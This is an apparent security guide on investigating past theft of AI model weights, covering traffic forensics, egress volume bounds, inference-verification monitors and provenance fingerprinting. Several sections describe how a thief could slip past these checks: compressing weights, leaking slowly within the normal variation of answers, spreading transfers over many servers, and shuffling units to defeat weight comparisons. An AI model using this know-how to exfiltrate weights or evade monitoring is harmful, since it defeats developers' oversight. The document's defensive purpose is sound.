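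Terrence Koeman, of the production company MediaMonks, had better evidence because he had kept recordings of incoming packets, the small units in which networks carry data, from November 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, spoke to him and reported that some packets contained a heartbeat message with contradictory lengths. Their contents matched the attack code that became public five months later, though this is less surprising than it sounds because the message is only eight bytes long and leaves little room for variation. The recordings were on magnetic tape in a vault, where an intruder on Koeman's network could hardly have altered them. The senders' addresses seemed to belong to a group of machines that was recording conversations on public chat networks. EFF thought this activity made more sense for an intelligence agency than for ordinary criminals.

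EFF asked other network operators to search their own recordings, but nobody appears to have confirmed or refuted the finding since. The Berkeley laboratory had no recordings from that November. Durumeric and colleagues do not mention the finding, and their honeypot, which was running by some point that month, detected nothing. This is only weak evidence against Koeman, because Ars Technica reported that he had found requests to just two of his development servers, about five minutes apart. If his reading is right, somebody knew of Heartbleed at least five months before the disclosure. But incoming packets alone show only an attempt, not what the servers sent back.

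### What to do without full recordings

Netresec, which sells tools for analysing recorded traffic, argues in *PCAP or it didn't happen* that only full traffic recordings could reliably reveal Heartbleed attacks from before the disclosure. Summaries of addresses and data volumes were not enough, because the sign of an attack was inside the packets. Netresec advises keeping at least seven days of traffic and notes that many organisations keep several months' worth.

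Storing all network traffic can be expensive for an AI developer. A connection that carries an average of 10 gigabits per second fills about 108 terabytes of storage a day, or 39 petabytes a year. A company could instead record only the traffic of machines that hold weights, or keep only the unencrypted part of each message. The unencrypted part would have been enough to find Heartbleed attacks, but in 2012 nobody knew which part of a message would matter. A search like Berkeley's would also be harder now, because version 1.3 of the TLS standard, which protects most web connections today, hides the type of each message too.

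Investigators without recorded traffic can sometimes find signs of an attack by comparing records that are uninformative on their own. In *Finding the bleeders*, Wesemann (2014) examined a community college's server that had been exposed for about 36 hours after the disclosure. He searched for connections that appeared in the firewall's log but not the web server's. The first address he found belonged to a public testing service, which suggested that the method worked. Another address, in Malaysia, had connected about every five seconds for 20 minutes without appearing in the web server's log. After a five-minute pause, it sent about 60 ordinary requests, and the server redirected all of them to the login page. Wesemann thinks the visitor had probably tried to steal session cookies, the codes that keep users logged in, and then failed to get in with them. The redirected requests make this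 inference much stronger than the gap between the two logs would alone.

### The integrity checker that missed intruders

A detection tool can also miss a trace that is present. Employees use the Ivanti Connect Secure gateway to reach their company's network from outside. Attackers were exploiting flaws in it by December 2023, before the flaws were public. Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool compares the files on the gateway with known good copies. One version runs on the gateway itself. According to TechTarget, Ivanti released an external version in January 2024 after attackers had manipulated the internal one. CISA (2021) had earlier relied on such a check, strongly encouraging users of the same product line, then called Pulse Connect Secure, to run the integrity tool immediately.

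On 29 February 2024, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries warned that the checker was unreliable. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* (2024) reports that investigators found web shells on gateways where both the internal and external versions of the checker had detected no problem. They identified the malicious files by using memory and disk forensics alongside the checker. They also found signs that intruders had removed their traces and returned gateways to an apparently untouched state. From its own laboratory tests, CISA concluded that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset.

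Ivanti rejected the laboratory finding. It replied that nobody had seen the technique in a real attack and that an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the gateway. It said it knew of no intruder who had stayed on a gateway after the customer installed the updates and successfully reset it. Ivanti had also released an improved external checker two days before the warning, and CISA itself advised customers to run it.

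Most of Ivanti's reply concerns whether an intruder could still be on a repaired gateway. Ivanti may well be right about that, although CISA's advice to assume the worst is reasonable for a company protecting something as valuable as model weights. But an investigation into past theft has to establish whether an intruder was ever there. Ivanti acknowledges that its checker provides a snapshot of the gateway's current state and cannot necessarily detect earlier activity once the gateway is clean again, so a clean scan in March is poor evidence that there was no intruder in January.

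Durumeric and colleagues found a fault in their own scanner, which tested whether servers were still vulnerable to Heartbleed. It recorded a server as safe unless a test showed otherwise, so it also recorded servers as safe when their tests timed out. By comparing repeated scans, they estimated that this gave wrong results for 6.5 to 10.5 percent of servers. A company that checks thousands of machines for signs of an intruder should make sure its tools record incomplete checks as "unknown", and should count those cases before reporting that it found nothing.

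### Preserving evidence before the repair

Repairing a vulnerable machine often destroys traces of a break-in. Installing an update overwrites files and usually restarts the program, which clears its memory. Rebuilding the machine also wipes the disk. Operators still have good reasons to hurry, and CISA's advisory recommends installing security updates within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. If operators suspect a break-in, the advisory tells them to take affected machines offline and rebuild them in the first two steps, and to collect evidence such as running programs and recent network connections only in the fifth. An operator who followed that order literally would record the programs and connections of the rebuilt machine, and those of the original would be lost.

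A safer order starts with whatever disappears soonest:

1. Suspend the automatic deletion of logs, backups, recorded traffic and old servers.
2. Cut the affected machines off from the network, but leave them switched on.
3. Capture their memory, then copy their disks.
4. Save a list of accounts, active sessions and login tokens before revoking any of them.
5. Compute a hash of every copy, and store the copies where the intruder's accounts cannot reach them.
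6. Build replacement machines from clean, repaired software and change all exposed credentials.

Disconnecting a server from the network before capturing its memory may lose some detail about what the intruder was doing, but a company that fears for its weights should accept that loss, because the intruder could still be copying them. Replacement machines can take over the work while investigators keep the old ones. If there are too many servers to copy, investigators should start with those that have run longest without a restart, because their memory and disks may hold the earliest evidence from the window.

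Some evidence will be outside the company's control. CISA notes that the vendor manages Ivanti's gateways and that encryption may limit what a customer can collect from them, so it suggests examining the machines connected to them instead. If the flaw is in a supplier's product or a rented cloud service, the company should also ask the supplier at once to preserve its own records.

Investigators can postpone analysis until they have better tools or more staff, provided the material still exists. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to rebuild the timeline of an attack on its systems. The stored evidence needs as much protection as the systems it came from, because a full memory capture from an inference server contains a copy of the model's weights that somebody could steal.

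## Whether enough data left: bounding theft by volume

A company can often find out how much data its network sent out, even after the logs have expired and the disks are gone. For example, cloud companies charge for most data that leaves their networks, so an old bill may show a monthly total. That total can sometimes rule out theft over a network, because weights are large and the thief would have to send all of them.

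The argument compares two amounts. One is the size of the smallest copy that would be useful to a thief. The other is the unexplained egress, the data that left during the vulnerability window and that the company cannot attribute to a known purpose, such as answers to users or software updates. Measurements are imprecise, so the company should use the highest figure its records allow:

```
unexplained egress (at most) = total egress - explained egress + possible error
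```

If a network's unexplained egress during the window is smaller than the smallest useful copy of the model, nobody took the weights over that network. This holds whichever flaw an intruder used and however well they cleaned up the servers, as long as they could not falsify the counts or disguise the theft as explained traffic. However, unexplained egress larger than the model does not prove theft, since most networks carry some traffic that nobody has accounted for.

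### A terabyte in 90 days

A thief who copied a 1-terabyte model evenly over a 90-day window would need only about 1 megabit per second, roughly the rate of a low-quality video call. An alarm for sudden large transfers would probably miss a transfer that slow.

The theft is easier to see in the total egress over the whole window. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, write that companies serving models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. Suppose the servers holding our model send out 300 gigabytes a day. In 90 days they send 27 terabytes, and the stolen terabyte would be 3.7 percent of that. If the company can attribute 26.5 terabytes to known purposes, with a possible error of 0.3 terabytes, the unexplained egress is at most 0.8 terabytes, which is too little to include a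 full-size copy.

The count of outgoing data has to cover all the servers together. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 megabytes per server, which few operators would notice on a single machine.

To explain traffic to within a few percent, a company has to account for packet headers, which carry addresses and other delivery information. The network counts these headers, but they are missing from a total based only on the length of the answers the company's programs sent. They take up at least 40 bytes of a packet that usually holds no more than 1,500, or 2.7 percent, and far more if the server sends its answer a few letters at a time. A company that forgot the headers would find a gap almost as large as a stolen model, and one that allowed too much for them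 could overlook a real theft. It is safer to measure the overhead on a clean server that does the same work.

### Smaller copies

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality, far more than standard practice would suggest. The table applies those figures to the same model and the same 27 terabytes of traffic. Its last column assumes that 1 percent of the traffic, or 3 gigabytes a day, remains unexplained.

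| Copy | Average rate over 90 days | Share of all egress | Days until unexplained egress equals one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 1 terabyte | 1 megabit per second | 3.7% | 333 |
| Compressed 16 times, 62.5 gigabytes | 64 kilobits per second | 0.23% | 21 |
| Compressed 100 times, 10 gigabytes | 10 kilobits per second | 0.037% | 3 |

The company with 0.8 terabytes of unexplained egress has ruled out theft of a full-size copy, but that amount could include a dozen copies compressed by a factor of 16. Since the company cannot know what form a thief would have chosen, it should base its bound on the compressed size. Ruling out a full-size copy still lowers the probability of theft, because an intruder in a hurry may not have compressed the weights, and the company can weigh this with the other evidence.

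The last column also shows why long windows are a problem: unexplained traffic grows every day while the model stays the same size. With 1 percent of traffic unexplained, the company could not rule out theft of even a full-size copy if the flaw had been open for a year.

Separating the traffic by destination can help more than explaining all of it. Suppose that all but 50 gigabytes of the 27 terabytes went to customers as answers, through a single gateway. Even without explaining those 50 gigabytes, the company can conclude that no 62.5-gigabyte copy left outside the answers. An even smaller copy could still have left, or data could have been hidden in the answers.

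### Limits on outgoing data

A company can prepare for this kind of accounting by limiting how fast data may leave. Brown and colleagues note that Greenblatt proposed in 2024 that servers running language models should be able to upload only as much as customer demand requires. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" around the computing environments that hold its weights. The controls restrict the rate of outgoing traffic, and security systems can block a transfer that uses unusual bandwidth. The announcement does not include the maximum rate. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits over time until a thief could hardly finish copying the weights before being detected, even after breaking through most other defences. It also said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which an investigator needs to know to explain outgoing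 traffic.

A limit on outgoing data is also useful after the fact, because it bounds how much could have left even if every log is gone. Suppose a storage area for weights can send out no more than 2 gigabytes a day. Over 90 days, at most 180 gigabytes could have left, which is too little for the full terabyte but enough for a 62.5-gigabyte compressed copy. With a limit of half a gigabyte a day, the maximum is 45 gigabytes, which rules out the compressed copy as well.

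Inference servers are harder to restrict in this way because the limit has to be above customers' peak demand. If a service normally sends 300 gigabytes a day and is allowed to send 400, an intruder could use the difference to take a terabyte in 10 days. Investigators would then have to explain the traffic, as they would without a limit.

They also have to check that the limit was in force on every route throughout the window and that the intruder could not have changed it. Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work. That is normal for a new security measure, but the data that left through each exception needs a separate count.

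The egress limits were still in place in 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and said they make theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the next edition by the security blog ai.rud.is, the limits were again on the list, but Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the limits have gaps. In both editions, Anthropic says the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days. These are among the attackers most likely to have used an undetected flaw to steal weights.

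Anthropic has described the limits as a step towards networks with no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototypes and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

### Copies that the total misses

Some thefts would not appear in the company's unexplained egress at all.

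| Route | Why the total misses it | Records that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone carries out a drive or a server | Nothing crosses the network | Building access records and equipment inventories |
| An insider misuses approved access | The company may have counted the transfer as explained | Requests for access to the weights, and who approved them |
| A thief takes a backup from another site | The weights left the main site legitimately | The backup site's logs and egress totals |
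| A thief takes a copy held by a cloud partner | The partner's network carries the traffic | The partner's logs and egress totals |
| A thief takes only a small fine-tuned part | The file is too small to stand out | Logs of file reads |

Developers often adapt a model to a special task by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the rest unchanged. These added numbers may take up less than a gigabyte, and they are useful to anyone who already has the original model, for instance because its developer published it. Investigators cannot account for a busy network's traffic precisely enough to rule out a theft of that size.

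Insiders complicate the volume bound because they can give a plausible reason for a transfer. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a system in which employees who need temporary access to weights must use a physical security key, state a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires. Investigators can compare such approvals with the data that left.

If a model is sold through cloud companies, an investigation needs a separate egress total from each of them for the same window. Anthropic, for example, offers its main models directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, and its own egress total could not reveal a copy made inside a partner's data centre. It requires partners to have equivalent security controls, including audit logs and approval of access. The critical forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*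 notes that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and argues that this has to include such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

An intruder can also copy weights from the company's storage to another customer's account with the same cloud provider, and that transfer may never count as internet traffic. One of Anthropic's ten controls blocks writing weights to storage outside its own perimeter, and investigators can check such a control's settings and logs.

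### Checking the answers

Answers to customers are the hardest traffic to bound because an inference server has to send them. An intruder who controls the server could hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers, and the company would count that data as legitimate traffic.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a check called inference verification. A language model writes in short pieces of text and uses random numbers to choose each one. The random numbers are generated from a starting value, the seed. A second server with the same weights, software, request and seed should therefore write almost the same answer, and an answer altered to carry other data will differ from it. The check has three steps:

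1. The gateway between the inference servers and the customers records every request and answer, together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the code.
2. An isolated, trusted server replays a random selection of the requests.
3. The security team investigates if the two sets of answers differ by more than a set limit.

Even an honest server's answers do not always match, because computers round off numbers and small differences in the order of calculation can change the next piece of text. An intruder may be able to hide some data within this normal variation, so the check limits how much data can leave but does not stop theft completely. For one model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues put the limit at less than 0.5 percent of the information in the traffic. (They give the false-alarm rate as below 1 percent in the abstract and as 0.01 percent in the introduction.)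 They estimate that, for a service sending a terabyte a day, the check would increase the time needed to steal a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

That estimate assumes the weights can't be compressed. If the thief compressed them by a factor of 16, the 200 days would shrink to less than two weeks. In our 90-day example, 0.5 percent of 27 terabytes is 135 gigabytes, so the check would rule out the theft of a full-size copy but not of two compressed ones. The check also assumes that the intruder has no other way to send data out of the server, so a company needs both the check and the egress count.

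### Evidence that accumulates

One differing answer means little when honest servers produce them too. But if a company tests every answer separately and waits long enough, it will eventually get a false alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers while keeping the risk of a false alarm fixed. (Keri Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the paper by Rinberg and colleagues.)

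Their method is like betting against the server's honesty. A gambler starts with one dollar, cannot go into debt, and bets on each answer at odds that would be fair or slightly unfavourable if the server were honest. Against an honest server, the gambler has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever holding 200 dollars, however long the game lasts. If the gambler does reach 200 dollars, the server is probably not honest.

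In the simplest version, the monitor looks for one kind of suspicious difference and multiplies its score after each answer by

```
1 + λ × (A - q)
```

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ is the size of the bet, fixed before the answer arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that q is 10 percent and λ is 5. A suspicious answer (A = 1) multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. For an honest server the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If half of the answers are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 11 answers.

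The real monitor averages seven such scores, one for each kind of difference, and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200, which gives a false-alarm risk of 0.5 percent. Another 0.5 percent covers the chance that the estimates of q were too low, so the total risk is 1 percent for the whole monitoring period, whether it lasts a day or several years.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four openly available models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Between 41 and 87 percent of the honest answers differed somewhere from the replay. For each model, they used 250 honest answers to set up the monitor and 250 more requests to test it. They then drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers from each set of test results. These streams show how much the order and choice of answers matter, but they are not independent trials.

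The monitor detected the simpler attack, in which the intruder does not know the seed, in every stream. It raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model, and raised none in honest streams. For comparison, the researchers tried a rule that raises the alarm at the first piece of text that Rinberg and colleagues' method classes as dangerous. This rule missed the simpler attack completely and raised an alarm in nearly every honest stream. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to turn their classes into alarms, so this result counts against one crude way of using their method but doesn't refute their limit on how much data can leave.

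The monitor performed much worse against an intruder who knows the seed, as one who controls the whole server plausibly would. The researchers tested three leak rates on each of four models. Of the 12 combinations, the monitor caught every stream in three, some streams in another three, and none in the other six within 250 answers. On one model, it caught no streams at any of the three rates.

The missed leaks were slow. The fastest one on that model carried about 0.03 bits per piece of text, so leaking a full terabyte would take some 270 trillion pieces, and leaking a copy compressed 16 times would take about 17 trillion. A company knows roughly how much text it served during the window, and can compare that amount with these figures to get another volume bound. It would first have to repeat the test on its own model and servers, since the detectable rate varied so much among the four. Ortega-Fernandez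 and colleagues also point out that slow leaks are still enough to steal small secrets. As with Heartbleed, those could include passwords that lead to the weights.

### Replaying old requests

A company that discovers a flaw months late can still run the check, because a replay works as well on old requests as on new ones. It needs to have stored:

- the complete requests and answers, exactly as the gateway received them;
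- the seed and other settings used for each answer;
- the model weights and software versions of the time, with suitable hardware to run them;
- proof that nobody altered these records, for instance because the gateway wrote them to a store that allows only additions.

A live monitor that replays only some requests must keep its selection secret, or the intruder could use the others. An investigator checking afterwards avoids this problem, because the intruder has already finished, and can replay everything from a suspicious period. Scoring each account separately may also help, because a few altered answers could disappear among thousands of honest ones. In the test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, every answer in an attacked stream came from the attacked server.

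This method is harder to use after the fact because it has to learn the normal rate of differences from a period when the server was certainly clean. The company can't identify that period if it doesn't know when the vulnerability window opened, and learning from an already compromised server could make the intruder's changes look normal. The company might instead rebuild the old system on clean machines and learn the normal rate from new answers collected there. The 1 percent guarantee would then hold only if the rebuilt system and the requests resembled the originals closely enough.

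Storage is a minor expense. In our example, ninety days of answers fill 27 terabytes, and even with the requests added, the total is far smaller than a recording of all network traffic. Customers' privacy is a greater obstacle. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety plans, the company has offered many customers "zero data retention", which leaves nothing to replay. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, mainly to detect misuse that is visible only across many requests. If a company with that policy discovered a 90-day window on the day the window closed, it could check only the last 30 days.

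Inference verification has begun to move from research into practice. On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic the prototype checks. It started the project mainly because it feared that attackers might secretly modify its models. During development, it also began to sign all its internal inference traffic cryptographically so that it can detect alterations. By the time of the report, the company had found one rare, harmless fault through the signatures.

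For most past windows, the seed is likely to be the missing item, because a company has little reason to keep seeds unless it plans to replay answers. Without seeds, investigators can still test whether a large set of answers statistically resembles the model's usual output. Rinberg and colleagues note that such tests cannot verify any individual answer, so a small leak could easily go undetected.

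## Looking for the stolen copy

If logs, disks and traffic records can't show whether the weights were stolen, the company can look for a copy outside its own systems. A thief may publish or sell the weights, a rival may release a model derived from them, or police or an intelligence service may find a copy and warn the company. Finding a genuine copy with someone unauthorized to have it proves that the weights got out, but not that they got out through the newly discovered vulnerability.

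### Leaks that surfaced in public

NovelAI sells AI-generated stories and pictures. In October 2022, days after the company launched its picture generator, someone posted its source code and models for download. NovelAI confirmed that an intruder had got into its code repositories. Users could check that the files were genuine because the leaked model produced nearly the same picture as the paid service when given the same prompt and seed.

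In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for it. About a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. A researcher with official access compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched. Any approved recipient could have passed the files on, so the leak did not require a break-in at Meta.

In January 2024 an anonymous account posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model the French company Mistral offered only as a paid service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was a compressed, watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2.

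In the Mistral case, and apparently in Meta's, the files came from someone who had received them legitimately. A company that finds its weights on the internet while investigating a flaw should therefore also check whether a customer or partner leaked them. It may also be able to narrow down when the copy was taken. If the hash of the published file matches a version that the company saved on 3 May, the copy cannot have been taken before then. If the company had closed the flaw in April, the thief used another route.

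Some of the "leaks" and "thefts" in the headlines of 2026 were not thefts of model weights. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model restricted to about 40 companies, without permission since its release. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. Using a model this way does not require a copy of its weights, and the developer can cut off the access after discovering it. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code Leak* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, covers Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. The leak in the title was Anthropic's accidental publication of 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool. As the entry describes them, neither event involved weights.

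Police or an intelligence service could warn the owner of a theft that nobody advertises. For example, a service that watches a foreign agency's network might see a terabyte-sized model arrive there. But the service may not want to reveal how it knows, and the owner can do little with the bare claim that somebody has its model. The owner should ask for details to compare with its own records, such as a file name, a size, a date or, best of all, a hash. If the service has obtained the file, the owner can compare the weights directly.

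### Comparing the weights

If a thief continues training a stolen copy, its hash changes, but the model still resembles the original in ways that are hard to remove. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether two models started from separate sets of random numbers, as they would if two developers had each trained one from scratch.

Their test uses the fact that the order of a model's units is arbitrary. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block contains thousands of units, each with its own row of weights. If someone swaps two units in a block together with all their connections, the model gives exactly the same answers. Two separately trained models should therefore have nothing in common in the order of their units, while a copy keeps the original order even after further training. The test has four steps:

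1. Take the same table of weights from the same block of both models, with one row per unit.
2. Pair each row of the first table with a row of the second, so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall.
3. Calculate the rank correlation r between the positions of the paired rows.
4. Convert r into a p-value, the chance of a correlation at least this high if the models were unrelated, and combine the p-values from all the blocks.

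The formula for the third step is

```
r = 1 - 6 × (sum of d²) / (h × (h² - 1))
```

where d is the difference in position within a pair and h is the number of units. If every unit is paired with the one in the same position, every d is 0 and r is 1. If the pairing is random, r is close to 0. The smallest version of Llama 2 has about 11,000 units per block, so even a correlation of 0.05 would be more than five standard deviations from 0.

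The p-value is exact if the random starting numbers are equally likely to come in any order and the training method treats all units alike. Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions. The owner knows how it trained its own model, so it can rely on the p-value without trusting anything the suspect says.

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of the smallest Llama models. The p-value was negligible for all 69 related pairs, and between 0.16 and 0.60 when Llama 2 was paired with each of four unrelated models. The test detected the relationship between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it, even though Llemma had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than a third of the number Meta had used for Llama 2.

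Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that miqu is related to Llama 2, as Mensch had said. Their test cannot show whether one model descends from the other or both have a common ancestor. Any other model built on Llama 2 would also match Mistral's, even if nobody had stolen anything from Mistral. A match is much stronger evidence of theft when the company trained its model from scratch and never released the weights.

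A thief can defeat this first test by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second one. Each unit computes two intermediate values, and a shuffle has to move both together. The second test pairs the units of the two models once by the first value and once by the second, and checks whether the pairings agree. Its result is not proven to be a p-value, but the results for 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and the results for every related pair were close to 0. The researchers also replaced the units in a descendant of Llama 2 with newly trained ones, one block at a time. The test detected the relationship in all 32 cases, even in the replaced block.

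Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, need only one table from each model, the embeddings, in which every token has a row of numbers. They calculate the rotation that best turns one table into the other and measure how close it comes to a mere reordering of the n columns. The resulting score, the trace, is n for identical models. For unrelated models and an order chosen in advance, it would be close to 0. Because the method searches all possible orders for the best one, the p-value has to include the number of orders, n!:

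```
p ≈ n! × exp(-trace² / 2)
```

With 896 columns, the trace has to exceed about 102 before the p-value falls below 1. Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They deleted its embeddings and trained new ones for a different vocabulary, as a thief might to disguise a copy. After 1.6 billion tokens the trace was 94.5, which is not significant. After 3.3 billion it was 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰.

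Numbers this extreme depend on the assumption that every rotation is equally likely for unrelated models. Zhang and Goldstein prove this for a table of fresh random numbers, which a trained model's table no longer is. They also trained four small models from two random starts on two collections of text, and only models with the same start matched, which supports the assumption. A rival that happened to start from the same random numbers would therefore look like a thief. The owner should rule this out if both companies used the same public training software.

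Crude attempts to hide a copy tend to ruin it. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embeddings themselves, the trace fell by only 0.2 percent, but the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell from 50 to 27 percent, barely better than guessing. Pruning, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it, is a more serious problem. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports that heavy pruning makes some weight-based fingerprints collapse, while its own method, which compares how models direct their attention within a text, still gave similarities of at least 0.98. Zhang and Goldstein's method did link a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had pruned to make it.

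### Testing through answers alone

If the suspect sells access to a model but keeps the file private, the owner can only send it requests. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, developed a test for this situation. A model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from earlier on, so it carries a faint trace of the order in which it saw its training data. The owner takes a large sample of passages from that data and calculates

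```
score = rank correlation of log(P_suspect / P_reference) with position in training
```

P_suspect is the probability that the suspect model assigns to a passage, and P_reference is the probability that a model known to be unrelated assigns to the same passage. Dividing P_suspect by P_reference removes much of the effect of passages that are easy to predict with any model.

The p-value is exact if the owner shuffled its training data at random, because an unrelated model cannot reflect that order, even if its developer used exactly the same texts. Developers usually shuffle their data, so they can often run this test on models they have already trained. The test requires the original order, which is therefore another record to preserve.

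Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with published training data. For all but six, the p-value was around 1 in 100 million or lower. The three with the highest p-values had become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also showed that Pythia's documentation listed the wrong training set for one model, whose memory matched a different set with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

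The correlations are tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1 for unmodified models, so the owner has to send many passages, and more if the model has been trained further. For one OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the data in question, getting a p-value below 1 in 10 billion took 64 million tokens of requests. For another, with 2.3 trillion further tokens, 256 million tokens of requests gave a p-value below 1 in 10,000.

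Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a typical test would have cost about 180 dollars at the May 2025 prices of one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The test also works, less efficiently, on services that return only text and no probabilities. Keeping the test secret may be harder than paying for it, because the estimate assumes 8 million passages, and a supplier with something to hide could notice so many odd requests and block the account.

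Sometimes the owner has only text that the suspect model wrote, such as posts on social media. One version of the test counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another can work with a few hundred tokens, but the owner has to repeat the last part of the training several times with the data in a new order. In small-scale trials, the second version could no longer reliably detect the copy once the suspect had trained it on as little as 1 percent more data.

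Comparing the two models' answers to the same questions would be simpler, but it can falsely implicate an innocent developer. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried such a method on two Pythia models from separate training runs on nearly the same data. Their similarity was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a model derived from it. The method's p-value for the unrelated pair was about 1 in 100,000, which would normally count as strong evidence of copying. Two newer papers try to address this problem. *Stemma* (2026) warns that methods tied to particular answers may fail when someone adapts the model or changes its instructions, and reports that its own method separates related from unrelated models more consistently. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods rely on thresholds drawn from experience, and proposes a method with statistical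 guarantees.

### Planted fingerprints

An owner can also prepare for theft by training a secret fingerprint into the model. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method. The developer trains the model on pairs of a key and a response, and later sends the keys to a suspect model to see whether it gives the same responses.

The strength of the evidence is easy to calculate if the developer drew the responses at random and kept them secret. Suppose there are ten keys, each with a response drawn from a list of 1,000 words. An unrelated model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the right word for any one key, and about a 1 in 4 trillion chance of getting at least five right. A stolen copy can therefore still be identified if it gives the right response to only five of the ten keys.

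How well the fingerprint pairs survive in a stolen copy depends on how the developer planted them. *FPEdit* (2025) explains that ordinary training stores the pairs weakly, so later training overwrites them, and it edits selected weights instead. In tests by *Fingerprint Vector* (2024), pruning did less damage than further training or merging the copy with another model. Recent methods are more durable. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a coded message over many answers and recovered nearly all of it after three kinds of further training. Pruning more of the model, up to 40 percent, made the message less reliable, but the researchers could still decode it in most settings.

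The weakness of this approach is that the keys must stay secret. *CTCC* (2025) points out that once a key becomes public, a thief can filter it out of incoming requests. Each test also reveals a key to the suspect, so the owner should hold some back. *iSeal* (2025) ties the fingerprint to an encryption key to prevent thieves from finding and removing the fingerprint, and impostors from claiming someone else's model by guessing.

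Unusual training data can act as an unplanned fingerprint. Zhang and Goldstein cite Llama3-V, which was found to derive from the Chinese model MiniCPM partly because it could read rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, an ability few developers would have had the data to train.

A company could also plant a different fingerprint in each copy it gives to a partner or installs in a data centre. If a stolen copy turned up, the fingerprint would show where it came from, and therefore whether the thief could have used the flaw under investigation. The company has to plant the fingerprints before a theft, so starting now could help with the next model but not with a window that has already closed.

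### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later an account called HonestAGI posted a paper accusing Huawei of building it from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Alibaba had already published that model for anyone to download, so the dispute was about credit and honesty, not stolen files. But a company claiming that a rival had built a model from its secret weights would have to make the same kind of argument.

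*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple measurement. Each layer of a model has four tables of weights that control its attention. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers vary. Plotting these values from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model, and they correlated the curves of different models. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

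Yoon and colleagues checked the method on models whose origins were known. One was a Qwen model that Alibaba had built by converting a smaller one into a "mixture of experts", a design in which only parts of the model process each token. The curves of these two models were similar. The researchers believe Huawei converted Qwen-2.5 14B in the same way.

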